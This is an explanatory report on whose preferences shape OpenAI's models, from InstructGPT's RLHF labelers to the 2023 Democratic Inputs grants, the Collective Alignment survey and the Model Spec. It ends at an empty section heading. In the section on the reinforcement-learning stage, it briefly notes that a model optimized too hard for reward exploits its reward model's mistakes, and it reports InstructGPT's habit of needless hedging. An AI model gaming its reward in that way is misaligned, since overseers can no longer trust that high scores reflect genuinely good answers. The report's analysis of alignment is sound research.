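# Whose feedback trains OpenAI's models, from the InstructGPT labelers to Democratic Inputs

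## The InstructGPT paper of 2022 and the people its model was aligned to

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its language models partly on human judgments of what a good answer is. A model trained only to predict the next word of internet text does not reliably follow instructions, so OpenAI pays people to write good answers and rank the model's own attempts, then trains the model toward the kind of answer they ranked highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It raises the question of whose judgments the model learns from, which better engineering does not settle.

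OpenAI first brought this research into a product with InstructGPT, a family of models built on its earlier GPT-3. InstructGPT models were already the default on the company's API, through which outside developers use its models, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) appeared in January of that year. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wrote that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and did not claim that it aligned the model to anything broader, such as "human values".

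### From demonstrations to a reward

Labelers, the paid contractors who write example answers or rank a model's answers for training, first wrote demonstrations, the answers they thought a good model should give, for about 13,000 prompts. They had also written most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 and the team needed prompts to start with. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations.

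Next came rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt a labeler saw between four and nine answers and put them in order. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six. From these OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the answer. Training minimized this loss:

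$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeler ranked lower, and $r_\theta$ the reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two rewards into the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. This probability is one half when the rewards are equal and close to one when $y_w$ has a much higher reward. The loss falls as the reward model assigns higher probability to the choices labelers made.

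The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model toward higher scores. Because a model optimized too heavily for reward ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, kept the model close to its starting point. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Nobody read the answers during this stage. The reward model replaced the labelers, so the model was trained toward whatever the reward model had learned from their rankings, including their quirks.

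The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

### The labelers and the researchers who chose them

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data labelers. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close touch with them.

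OpenAI first screened candidates on four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent or political, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own. Candidates also ranked answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared the rankings with theirs. They wrote replies to a small set of delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic traits. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a grade of 6 out of 7, though the researchers described their final choice as subjective.

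The available information about these labelers comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that only 19 of them answered. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or roughly four, four and three people. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. One more reply could have moved any of these shares by several points, and nothing is on record about the half of the team that did not respond.

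The researchers' preferences shaped the model through both the selection of labelers and the labelers' written instructions. Three of the four selection criteria favored candidates whose judgments matched the researchers' or whose writing the researchers rated highly. The team revised the instructions during the project and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. The guide for the final evaluations defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers. It explained, for example, that "the president" need not mean the American president, and that an answer to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

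One of InstructGPT's faults was a habit of hedging. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model produced a paragraph on why nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. They thought labelers may have tended to favor answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference from the rankings.

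OpenAI's researchers also decided which values labelers should prioritize when values conflicted. While producing training data, labelers were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers said they really cared about. The researchers didn't use that order in training because teaching a model when to refuse a request raised design problems that they left for later work. As a result, the models in most cases followed a user's instruction even where it could lead to real harm, which the researchers called perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

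### "Who are we aligning to?"

Section 5.2 of the InstructGPT paper describes the groups whose preferences did or did not shape the model. The labelers shaped it most directly, by supplying the demonstrations and rankings. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and their preferences depended partly on their instructions, on being paid for the work, and on who was paying them. The researchers also shaped the model by writing those instructions and deciding edge cases, and OpenAI as an organization shaped it through them.

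Customers of the API influenced the model less directly, because their prompts determined what the training covered. The researchers also saw a problem with this, since a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. A business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Labelers could not see where a prompt came from or where its answer would go.

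The wider public had no say in the training, and OpenAI's customers did not represent it. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the customer base toward the company's networks. People who are affected by language models but never use them were represented even less.

Ouyang and colleagues said they aimed to show that the technique can align a model to a specific group for a specific application, and that they were not claiming the researchers, the labelers or the customers were the right source of preferences. They also argued that wider participation would not solve the problem, because no single system can suit everyone's preferences at once or make trade-offs that everyone would endorse. They suggested training models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, so that communities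 with different values could each use a version they endorsed. They acknowledged that a model tuned for one group can still affect everybody else, and that someone must decide which groups get a version and how people can opt out.

In its announcement, OpenAI went a little further than the paper. It said it was studying disagreements among labelers so that it could condition its models on the values of more specific populations, and that it must ultimately establish "responsible, inclusive processes" for such decisions. Its first attempt at this was a round of ten grants in 2023.

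### How far the labelers' agreement reaches

The paper offers some evidence that the 40 contractors were not an unusual sample. OpenAI hired a separate group of held-out labelers, who judged InstructGPT's answers but took no screening test and supplied none of its training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers, so the screening is unlikely to explain the agreement.

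The researchers ran a similar check on the reward model. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of unseen labelers 69.6% of the time and those of labelers in the training data 72.4% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about seven-eighths as large for unseen labelers.

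These results show that the model had not merely fitted the habits of particular individuals, which is a narrower claim than readers may take from them. In the reward-model test, both groups of labelers belonged to the same screened team. The held-out labelers had not been screened, but they came from the same two vendors and did the same paid job, presumably under the same written guidance. If the vendors' workers are younger than the public, more educated or more comfortable in English, both sets of labelers share that skew, and comparing them cannot reveal it. A sample that represents the public would have to include people who never sign up for online piecework.

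The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to agree on. Someone who asks for a summary and gets a rambling continuation of the article will prefer the summary, whatever their politics. Only about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. High agreement on the rest is little evidence of agreement on questions that divide people. The average also doesn't show which comparisons labelers disagreed on. If they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%, two of them picked at random would still agree about 72.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called the held-out experiment preliminary and wrote that more work was needed on broader groups and on inputs where people disagree.

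What happens to a disagreement once it enters the training is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model's loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.6$, which makes the learned gap in reward $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. So far the split has survived intact. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and the solution has a known form:

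$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\pi$ those of the trained one. If A and B start with equal odds and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favor of A become $e^{0.41/0.1}$, about 58 to 1. The trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time, and the view of two labelers in five has all but vanished.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that, in general, the optimal policy raises each side's share of support to the power $1/\beta$. In their example, an 80/20 split at the same penalty leaves the minority answer with a probability of 0.0001%. InstructGPT used a weaker penalty, 0.02, at which the 60/40 split would in theory become odds of more than 600 million to one. No real training run gets that far. InstructGPT's training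 stopped after 256,000 episodes and mixed in ordinary text, so the formula shows which way training pushes the model but doesn't predict its output. The result also depends on the starting model's probabilities. In an extreme case worked out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, however many people prefer it.

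Slocum and colleagues grant that some overweighting of the majority can help. When labelers disagree because some of them misread the question, a model that sides firmly with the majority filters out the error. But the method does not distinguish such mistakes from differences in moral conviction.

To save money, OpenAI had most of the comparisons in InstructGPT's data labeled by only one person, which made disagreements among labelers harder to detect. If labelers would have split 60 to 40 on a prompt, the data shows only one person's choice, and the reward model can learn about the split only from similar prompts. The researchers acknowledged that having several people label each comparison would help locate disagreements. They also acknowledged that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority.

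A later experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of raters matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained models on the ratings of different groups. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85% of cases, though the difference could be as small as one point on a five-point scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. These effects are modest, and the handling of disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than taking a majority vote did.

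### Opinions measured in the trained models

A year after InstructGPT, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia tested whose opinions OpenAI's models matched. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), they put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options with the distribution of answers among Americans overall and in 60 demographic groups, scoring a perfect match as 1.

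All 60 groups came closer to the overall American distribution than any of the models did. Feedback training had made OpenAI's models less representative. GPT-3 (davinci) scored higher on representativeness than text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF.

| Group of Americans | davinci, no feedback training | text-davinci-003, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
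| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Before feedback training, the models' answers matched conservatives and liberals equally well, and matched poorer Americans better than wealthier ones. Afterward, they matched liberals better than conservatives and wealthier Americans better than poorer ones. But the match with liberals also got worse, and it fell by more than the gap that opened between liberals and conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to the model's answers becoming less varied. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals differ among themselves. This is the pattern we would expect from the 60/40 arithmetic.

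Santurkar and colleagues also noted that the groups the models matched best resembled InstructGPT's labelers demographically, and that almost none of the labelers were over 65, a group the models matched poorly. This is suggestive at most, because OpenAI has not published who labeled the data for its production models, as they pointed out in a footnote. The published survey of labelers covers age, education, gender, ethnicity and nationality but not politics, income or religion, so the most striking part of the match cannot be checked. AI21's feedback-trained model also showed no such shift, which counts against the idea that human feedback pushes every model the same way. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that seven open-source reward models, none of them OpenAI's, best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which adds to that doubt.

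The 2023 figures describe models long since replaced, and the default behavior of OpenAI's models has changed. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examines what six models wrote about 107 political issues from that year's Swedish election. GPT produced mostly neutral or balanced text on 77 of them, whereas the 2023 figures showed near-unanimous approval of a president. However, a writing task and a forced choice between options are different tests.

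*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, is the broadest update to the Stanford work. It suggests that models' answers express a narrow range of values, and that balanced wording does not fix this. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among model-generated answers to everyday chatbot requests, such as help with writing or travel recommendations. The researchers had curated these answers by hand to express different values: religious and traditional against secular, and security against self-expression. Then 21 leading models answered the same requests freely. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular, self-expressive values and matched only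 41% of human preferences. The result is for all the models as a group, not OpenAI's alone, and it relies on a GPT-4o judge that agreed with human-made labels 80% to 91% of the time.

Labelers can rank only the answers they are shown, and InstructGPT's labelers were shown answers from OpenAI's own models. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. Standard training methods then failed to learn those preferences, even from a dataset with demographically balanced raters. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%, and the training methods then did much better. These results suggest that a more representative panel of labelers would change little if all the answers they ranked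 expressed similar values.

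## Ten grants in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon posted answers they found politically biased or offensive. The company responded the following February with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It accepted that many of the complaints were valid and published part of its guidelines for the reviewers who rated the model's answers. OpenAI told reviewers not to favor any political group, and called any bias that emerged anyway a bug.

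Even if the guidelines improved, OpenAI would still be writing them, as it had for InstructGPT. The company therefore proposed to let users customize ChatGPT, and to seek public input on its default behavior and on the "hard bounds" that no user could change. OpenAI wrote that if it tried to set all those bounds alone, it would break its charter's promise to "avoid undue concentration of power".

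### The call and its terms

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Audrey Tang, who ran Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, said the idea grew out of a long conversation with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba about using generative AI in deliberation.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people, make its code public and report by October 20, about three months after selection. The program was limited to questions about model behavior, such as when an assistant may give medical advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and whether its answers on women's rights should vary by country. OpenAI chose this scope because it could test a recommendation by changing a model's behavior and comparing the two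 versions. It left out AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits, though it acknowledged that the public could deliberate about those too.

OpenAI also said that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", so it would decide how to act on participants' recommendations. This fits poorly with its own definition of a democratic process, in which a broadly representative group deliberates and "ultimately" decides on an outcome.

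OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. According to its report *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries. The table draws on that report, the teams' accounts and the project descriptions that OpenAI (2023) published with the code.

| Team | Method | Main finding or product |
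|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts and the public judge sample requests, which then serve as precedents | Workshops produced lists of considerations for judging specific cases |
| Collective Dialogues | Online deliberation, then a search for rules that divided groups support | 75% to 81% of Americans surveyed supported three sets of guidelines |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small video calls with an AI facilitator | Taking part raised people's confidence that the public can help guide AI |
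| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Chatbot interviews about values, combined into a "moral graph" | Republicans and Democrats often agreed on which values were wiser |
| Aligned (Energize AI) | Live voting with an algorithm like the one behind Twitter's Community Notes | A platform for finding guidelines that polarized groups support |
| Generative Social Choice | A language model condenses written opinions into a few statements | Five statements represented 93 of 100 people "mostly" or "perfectly" |
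| Inclusive.AI | Underserved groups spread voting tokens across several statements | People saw voting as fairer when it showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say |
| Rappler, a Philippine news site | Focus groups with human or AI moderators | Participants found human moderators more engaging and trustworthy |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African artists for data about their work | Payment gave people a direct reason to take part |
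| Recursive Public (vTaiwan and Chatham House) | Online voting on statements, linked to face-to-face meetings | Early agreement on involving many kinds of stakeholders in regulation, division over pursuing superintelligence |

### Collective Dialogues and rules that divided groups support

Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group studies an issue and makes recommendations, can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tried to get a similar result in two weeks. They borrowed from peace negotiations, where mediators often begin with what both sides already accept.

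Their process started with 250 to 300 Americans, selected to match the census. Participants read about an issue, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody can vote on hundreds of answers, so software estimated the missing votes from the ones people cast. The team then scored each answer $x$ by its support in the group that liked it least:

$$B(x) = \min_g a_g(x)$$

where $a_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans like one answer, while 60% and 58% like another. The first scores 40 and the second 58, although their average support is nearly the same. This approach, known as bridging, rewards answers that no group strongly rejects.

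GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into policy clauses, and the team chose which clauses to keep. Experts from the team's own networks, including doctors and UN staff, revised the draft. In a second dialogue, 250 to 300 people criticized the draft and gave reasons for and against it, and the team revised it again. Finally, about 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

Konya and colleagues used the process to produce policies on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Recruiting participants cost between about $9,500 and $12,000 each time. Overall support was 75% for the medical advice policy, 81% for the one on wars and conflicts, and 78% for the one on vaccines, a topic the team chose because it was divisive. All three policies had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Under one clause of the vaccine policy, AI assistants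 should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict.

These percentages measure whether people could accept a finished policy, not whether they preferred it to an alternative. People can also agree with rules that contradict each other. In one vaccine dialogue with 273 participants, an estimated 55% agreed that where experts disagree, the AI should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. The same share agreed that it should admit the disagreement and give sources for all viewpoints. Among the age, religion and gender groups in the published results, the lowest support was 51% for avoiding the topic and 48% for giving sources, so bridging would rank avoiding the topic higher, though a direct vote between the two might well favor giving sources.

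Konya and colleagues acknowledged that the facilitators' judgment mattered a great deal, because the facilitators chose the background material, the questions, the experts and the clauses. They also said the method does not directly handle questions that must be decided without consensus.

### Generative Social Choice and its guarantee

A population with several distinct views may need several statements to represent it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents to describe in their own words how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, then looked for five statements that would represent them all.

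GPT-4 had two jobs. It predicted how each person would rate a statement they had never seen, and it wrote new statements for groups of people. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The algorithm therefore looks for the statement

$$\alpha^* = \underset{\alpha}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \max\nolimits_{(20)}\{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}$$

where $S$ is the set of people who don't yet have a statement, $u_i(\alpha)$ is person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\max_{(20)}$ picks out the 20th-highest rating. The 20 people who like $\alpha^*$ best are assigned to it and leave the pool. The algorithm repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements.

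Fish and colleagues proved that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Under this condition, there can be no group of 20 or more people who would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level but who each rate their assigned statement below it.

Suppose such a group existed. When the first of its members received a statement, everyone in the group was still in the pool, so at least 20 people in the pool rated some statement at the level in question. The algorithm must then have chosen a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least that high. All 20 people who received it, including that member, therefore rated it at that level or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

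The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement, which real models don't do. In a later version of the work, which used the newer GPT-4o on opinions about abortion, predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. So the team also tested its five chatbot statements on 100 new people, assigning 20 to each statement in the way that gave the best overall fit. Seventy-five said their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". This test is better evidence than the proof alone because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's predictions of what people think.

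Four of the five statements were about privacy and user control. This repetition is consistent with the written opinions, in which 72 of the original 100 participants had raised one or both themes. Of the seven people in the second sample who felt less well represented, four doubted that companies would respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. The method's guarantee of representation doesn't cover a group that small, because it applies only to groups that make up at least a fifth of the population. The pilot also had only 200 participants, while OpenAI had asked for 500. Even so, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method of its kind so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

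### Democratic Fine-Tuning and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argued that voting and bridging both collect the wrong thing. They pointed to an earlier project at Anthropic, a rival AI company, that had used bridging to gather principles from the public. One of those principles was "The AI should always do the right thing", which hardly anyone would oppose but gives a model very little guidance.

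Their own process began with a chatbot interview. Five hundred Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three messages that a user might send ChatGPT. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. When people answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when acting on that value. Participants could edit the card until it suited them.

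Next, participants read three stories written by GPT-4 about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. In one story, a parent shifted focus from inspiring discipline to igniting the child's curiosity. When most participants agreed that the change had made the person wiser, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress.

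The team found the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some people consider A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, then D gains from both judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone having to name the experts. In 60 interviews, the participant had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in those interviews was "Informed Autonomy". It rose toward the top of the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one value on one question, so it is weak evidence that the method brings out expertise.

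About 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report, also described little conflict. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the team dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

This agreement is hard to interpret because the stories may have persuaded some participants. The team had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how far a convincing story could sway people. Participants were also judging a graph, since the team had not yet trained a model on it. The team predicted in its first report that satisfaction would fall once such graphs had consequences some people disliked. With *Wise AI*, Klingefjord later raised $5,550 from other donors toward fine-tuning an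 open-source model.

### The lessons OpenAI drew

OpenAI published its lessons from the program in January 2024. Many teams had found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture people's more fundamental values, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect meaningful changes in their views. It gave no figures for this lesson, and some of the changes may be noise. Two random samples of 250 people from an evenly divided population can differ by almost nine percentage points by chance.

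Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. The teams behind all three methods above recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Matching a sample to the population by age or sex doesn't correct for a difference in attitudes toward AI, so the high approval figures may be somewhat inflated.

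People with little access to digital technology were hard to recruit, and the tools often worked badly for them. Rappler held more than a dozen consultations across the Philippines and used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, to transcribe discussions. Some of Whisper's errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said, so their views could be lost even though they had been consulted.

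Small groups with strong views could also be overruled. Every session of the Collective Dialogues included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and they lost under majority voting. Bridging would not necessarily have helped them, because it protects groups that the organizers have defined in advance, such as Republicans or people over 55. If a minority is spread thinly across those groups, a rule it opposes can still score high in every group. Similarly, the preferences of a minority of labelers in RLHF could almost disappear from the trained model.

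OpenAI described a tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions. The Case Law team offered one way to ease it in *Case Repositories* (2023), which proposed collecting real questions for an AI, having experts identify what matters in them, generating variations with a language model and asking the public to judge the results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because people can agree on what to do in a particular case even when they can't agree on the principle behind it. However, someone still has to decide which precedent a new case resembles.

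Nearly all the teams used AI in their processes, which made some participants nervous. The Collective Dialogues team found that people still trusted the process when it included steps without AI, such as expert editing and a final vote. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) calls the record of using language models for democratic functions "decidedly mixed". It argues for keeping them well away from formal decisions, but says they could improve informal public debate.

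### Money, scope and binding force

The program awarded $1 million in grants, and its three-month schedule left teams little time to reach beyond the populations that were easiest to recruit. All three methods detailed here were tested only on Americans. In the transcript of OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* Demo Day (September 2023), the Collective Dialogues team said that its goal was to align AI with humanity, and that it had started with the United States because that was easier. The small budget is not the most serious objection, though. If recruiting 1,500 people to consult on a rule costs about $10,000, a company can afford to do it regularly.

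The scope is harder to defend. OpenAI wrote in its call that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", yet it limited the grants to how models behave once they exist. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, had made a related objection before the program began. Boucher wrote that OpenAI had promised people influence over AI but not ownership, and that owners decide what gets built and who profits.

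OpenAI had no obligation to use the results. In a conversation published by archive.tw, Tang called for more investment in such work and wanted to be sure it was "not just a consultation". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses Inclusive.AI, which borrowed its voting methods from blockchain organizations, and points out that a vote on a blockchain can change the code automatically, while a vote about an ordinary AI model does not automatically change its training. The survey suggests that developers could put up money and forfeit it if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the voters decided, but OpenAI's grants included no comparable penalty.

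OpenAI defended the projects as prototypes. It had said from the start that improving the process mattered more than the specific answers, and that the program would complement government regulation rather than replace it. This defense is reasonable for the 2023 experiments. Binding a widely used product to the ten teams' results would have been reckless when opinions were unstable, samples were skewed and transcripts were faulty. But the defense justifies only a first round, and none of the three teams' papers reports training a model on what participants chose. OpenAI said it would take up that work itself, with a new "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

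## The collective alignment team and its survey of 1,000 people, 2024 to January 2026

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it into OpenAI's models. The team was also supposed to run pilots that used the grant teams' prototypes to steer those models. Over the next two years, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people, revised some wording in its published rules and released a dataset. OpenAI did not mention any of the ten prototypes in its reports on this work.

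It is unclear whether the team still exists. *Collective alignment*, OpenAI's August 2025 report on the survey, calls collective alignment "a research effort" and credits four core contributors, three of whom also worked on the dataset that followed in January 2026. The work was continuing in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

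### The Model Spec and its levels of authority

To act on public input, OpenAI needed written rules that the input could change. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented a first draft of the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The draft contained broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviors. OpenAI intended it as guidance for researchers and for the "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, similar to the instructions it had written for InstructGPT's labelers. It also planned to explore how far models could learn from the document directly.

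The public had two weeks to comment. OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority so that a model can tell which to follow when two conflict. The October 2025 version has five levels.

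| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | No instructions for making biological weapons |
| System | A message from OpenAI | No erotica or gore outside contexts such as science or art |
| Developer | Root and System rules | A company tells its customer service assistant not to offer free shipping |
| User | An explicit instruction from a developer or user | No gratuitous insults, unless the user asks for a roast |
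| Guideline | Context alone | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

In its August report, OpenAI said that the higher a rule stood in this hierarchy, the less likely it would be to adopt changes the public proposed. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, including the "hard bounds" on which OpenAI had proposed in 2023 to seek public input.

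OpenAI first reported a link between public input and the Model Spec in February 2025, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company said that about 1,000 people had reviewed model behavior and proposed rules in pilot studies, and that early insights had "directly informed some modifications". It didn't identify the modifications or the participants, or explain how it had turned their opinions into wording. It acknowledged that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

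### How rankings became proposed rules

According to its August 2025 report, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and born in more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI showed each participant five to 20 invented user requests for which it thought the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. One was a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Without ever reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four answers to each request and explained their ranking. They also scored criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

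Language models wrote all the answers. In its August account, OpenAI said that three of the four expressed different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and that GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. In OpenAI's later, slightly different description of the dataset, a model first generated several points of view and then wrote answers to match them, and OpenAI picked four of those answers at random.

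OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) instructed to rank the same answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on the principles about honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

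OpenAI tried two ways of turning those gaps into proposed rules:

- In the automated route, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the answers again under each draft, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- In the researcher-led route, a person read the responses and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it.

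The researcher noticed things the automated route missed and inferred from one conversation, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can read only so many responses, and OpenAI wrote that the manual route would not work well with many more participants. The automated route scales better, but it can optimize for the ranker's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledged that a different underlying model could produce different proposals.

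The surviving proposals went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks the survey could not detect, such as mass manipulation. Participants had no part in this stage and did not see the final proposals.

### The changes OpenAI adopted and refused

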